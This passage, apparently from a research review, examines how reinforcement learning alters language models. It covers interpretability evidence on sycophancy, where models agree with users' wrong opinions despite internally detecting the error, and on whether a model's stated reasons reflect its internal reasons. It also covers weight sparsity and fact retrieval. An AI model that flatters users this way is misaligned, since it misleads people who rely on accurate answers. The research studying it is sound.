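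RL changed this timing very little. It also didn't clearly improve the decisions, because all eight responses agreed on many prompts, which left GRPO with no learning signal. With the plain accuracy reward, the model missed fewer chances to speak (39.5%, down from 57.9%) but interrupted unnecessarily more often (32.9%, up from 23.2%). Its ability to distinguish when to speak from when to stay silent barely changed, with an AUC of 0.637 before and 0.640 after. RL seems to have shifted the model's threshold for speaking, which resembles the misplaced cut-off that Villuri and colleagues found in a smaller Qwen model.

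The model's stated reason for speaking matched the labelled reason 37.8% of the time before RL, 42.5% after training for accuracy, and 47.4% with the bonus. But in all three versions, probes applied before the model began reasoning found little sign of the reason it would later give. RL can apparently make explanations more accurate without making them better reports of an earlier internal reason.

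Mendi and Bent also repeated the accuracy training with three random seeds and found that these runs differed more from each other than models trained on the two rewards did. Many comparisons of a model before and after RL use a single run, so the smaller differences they report may be due to the seed. *Why2Speak* is also a weak test of the rewriting account, because RL that barely improves a model is unlikely to change much about how it computes its answers.

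### Where a user's opinion enters

Sycophancy is convenient for testing the override account because researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a user's wrong opinion. Most sycophancy studies use fully trained models, so they can show whether the model has a correct answer to override, but not whether RL caused the override.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025; not the team that developed TRACE) used the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B. Up to about layer 10, the model had no clear preference. Around layers 16–19, it began to favour the correct answer if the user had given no opinion, and the user's wrong answer if they had given one. They describe this as an override of learned knowledge, although in their results the model never strongly preferred the correct answer once the user had stated an opinion.

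Their patching experiment is inconclusive because they patched layer 32, Llama's last, where the hidden state almost completely determines the output. Replacing that hidden state with one from a prompt without the user's opinion made Llama much less sycophantic, and the reverse patch made it agree with the user 47% of the time.

Chen and colleagues patched every layer of the same model. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options, which changes the correct letter without involving any opinion. Patches in the control restored the original letter only from layer 17 on, where the model retrieves its answer. When a user's opinion had changed the letter, patches began to restore it around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the answer slot several layers before the model retrieved an answer.

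A small group of early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Silencing them removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. The later heads, which normally retrieve the correct answer, retrieved the user's answer instead. The model found the correct answer again when the researchers silenced the early heads, so it hadn't lost the ability to do so. But with the opinion present, it seems never to have retrieved the correct answer, rather than having retrieved it and replaced it at the last moment.

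A simple "Are you sure?" instead activated other heads, which came closer to a real override because they suppressed the model's original correct answer and promoted a new one.

Pandey (2026) makes the strongest claim for the override account in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. In twelve open models, Pandey found that many of the attention heads that respond most strongly to false statements also respond most strongly when a user states a false belief. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed the model's accuracy at judging facts, which went from 69% to 70%. The heads seem to help the model act on an error it has detected.

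Pandey also compared two versions of a Llama model with the same base weights but different later training. Sycophancy fell from 39% in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5% in Llama-3.3-70B, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 only fell from 57 to 51. Removing the associated direction from the hidden states increased sycophancy by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one. Meta may have changed many things between the two versions, so a controlled experiment is more useful. When Pandey used DPO to train Mistral-7B against sycophancy, the rate fell from 28% to 2%, but a probe trained on sycophancy detected false statements about as well as before.

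So later training can change behaviour a great deal while leaving the internal signal in place. But this training removed a bad habit, and the signal might not survive training that rewards the habit for thousands of steps. Pandey also found a similar overlap of heads in a base model, so the mechanism doesn't originate in RL.

Pandey's findings are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. A model may represent a claim as false without retrieving the true answer, just as a person can doubt that Sydney is the capital of Australia without thinking of Canberra. Silencing Pandey's heads makes a model more sycophantic, while silencing the opinion heads makes it less so, which suggests that the two groups have opposite functions.

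*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at every training stage of three open models. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase came afterwards, during RL with verifiable rewards, when OLMo 3's rate of agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. The same stage added only 1.5 points in Tülu 3. The rise in OLMo 3 is a surprising side effect of rewarding checkable answers, and the study doesn't identify its mechanism.

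### How much of the network changes

If RL only adds a habit or strengthens existing routes, it might not need to change many weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after RL or preference training such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with only 6–15% after imitation training. The changed weights were spread over nearly all parts of the network. When the researchers repeated two training runs but updated only those weights, they got almost exactly the same models.

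In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced part of this apparent sparsity to rounding. Developers often store weights in a format called bfloat16, which can't represent any number between 1 and about 1.008, so a weight of 1 that grows by 0.001 is still stored as 1. Using a measure designed for this format, the researchers found that RL left 36–92% of the weights unchanged. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, which made the small updates large enough to change the stored weights.

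Some of the pattern was real, however. Five RL runs that began from the same model but used different data and methods changed many of the same weights, more than chance would predict. Which weights RL changes therefore depends heavily on the starting model, so changes in a particular layer are little evidence of what the model learned from the reward.

The rank of a weight change is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, while *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single pattern accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning. These findings can both be true, because a change made of one strong pattern and thousands of faint ones has a high rank even if the faint ones contribute little to the improvement. *On the Implicit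 Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports this kind of structure, with one dominant pattern and many weaker ones.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained just 13 numbers (26 bytes) that adjusted its existing weights along fixed directions. Training them with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while training them by imitation raised it to 83%.

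Twenty-six bytes can't hold a new method for doing mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. This is good evidence for the selection account, but the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K in another set-up, so much of the 15-point gain may have come from prompting or format. The gains on harder tests were more convincing. Across six benchmarks, training the 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from training all the weights. Qwen may also have seen similar problems before, and Llama needed larger updates.

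The result also applies better to general habits than to memorised answers, because a few numbers can make a model reason more carefully on every problem but can't store thousands of unrelated wrong labels. A small change in the weights can also cause a large change in the computation, as it did with those 13 numbers, so counting changed weights can't rule out the rewriting account.

### Knowledge and access to it

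A model can fail to express a fact because it never learned the fact or because it can't retrieve it. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined this in OLMo 2. For rare facts, probes on the hidden states scored 84%, while the model's answers scored 54%. The gap narrowed in larger models. OLMo 2's training data is public, so the researchers could check which facts it contained. This gave them better grounds than most for attributing the gap to a failure to retrieve facts.

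They don't report how RL affected that gap, but they compared RL with imitation training for mathematical reasoning in versions of OLMo 2. They conclude that RL built real reasoning ability in the smaller models, while in the larger ones it mainly reduced the number of attempts needed to reach answers the models could already find. The benefits were smaller for code.

This may be one reason studies of the selection account disagree. If a small model can't yet solve a problem reliably, RL may have to create a new method, whereas a larger model may already have several good methods to select from. The evidence is still limited to one family of models and one kind of comparison. Because it comes from behaviour, it doesn't show that the smaller models compute their answers in a new way.

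### What small models can say about frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and several findings changed with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, the Countdown model almost never gave several answers, so Yeung and Ramaswamy couldn't repeat their test for a preserved correct answer. At 70 billion, silencing Pandey's shared heads no longer had a clear effect, probably because other parts of the network could perform the same function. The recall circuit in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also appeared in a smaller Qwen2.5 model but not in Llama, and its layer numbers wouldn't apply to a model with a different design.

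The weight measurements seem to generalize best. Mukherjee and colleagues included DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model trained for more than 8,000 RL steps, and found 86% of its weights unchanged. But weight measurements are also the least useful evidence for distinguishing between the three accounts.

Frontier models differ from these small models in training as well as size. The Countdown and *Why2Speak* runs lasted 100 to 150 steps on a single task, while frontier developers train on many tasks for much longer, often with several kinds of reward. Longer training gives more time for a computation that no longer increases reward to weaken, so the intact signals in small models may be only an early stage. Anthropic's tracing of the "say 48" feature shows that researchers can find a competing answer inside a frontier model, but outsiders can't patch Claude's hidden states or compare its snapshots.
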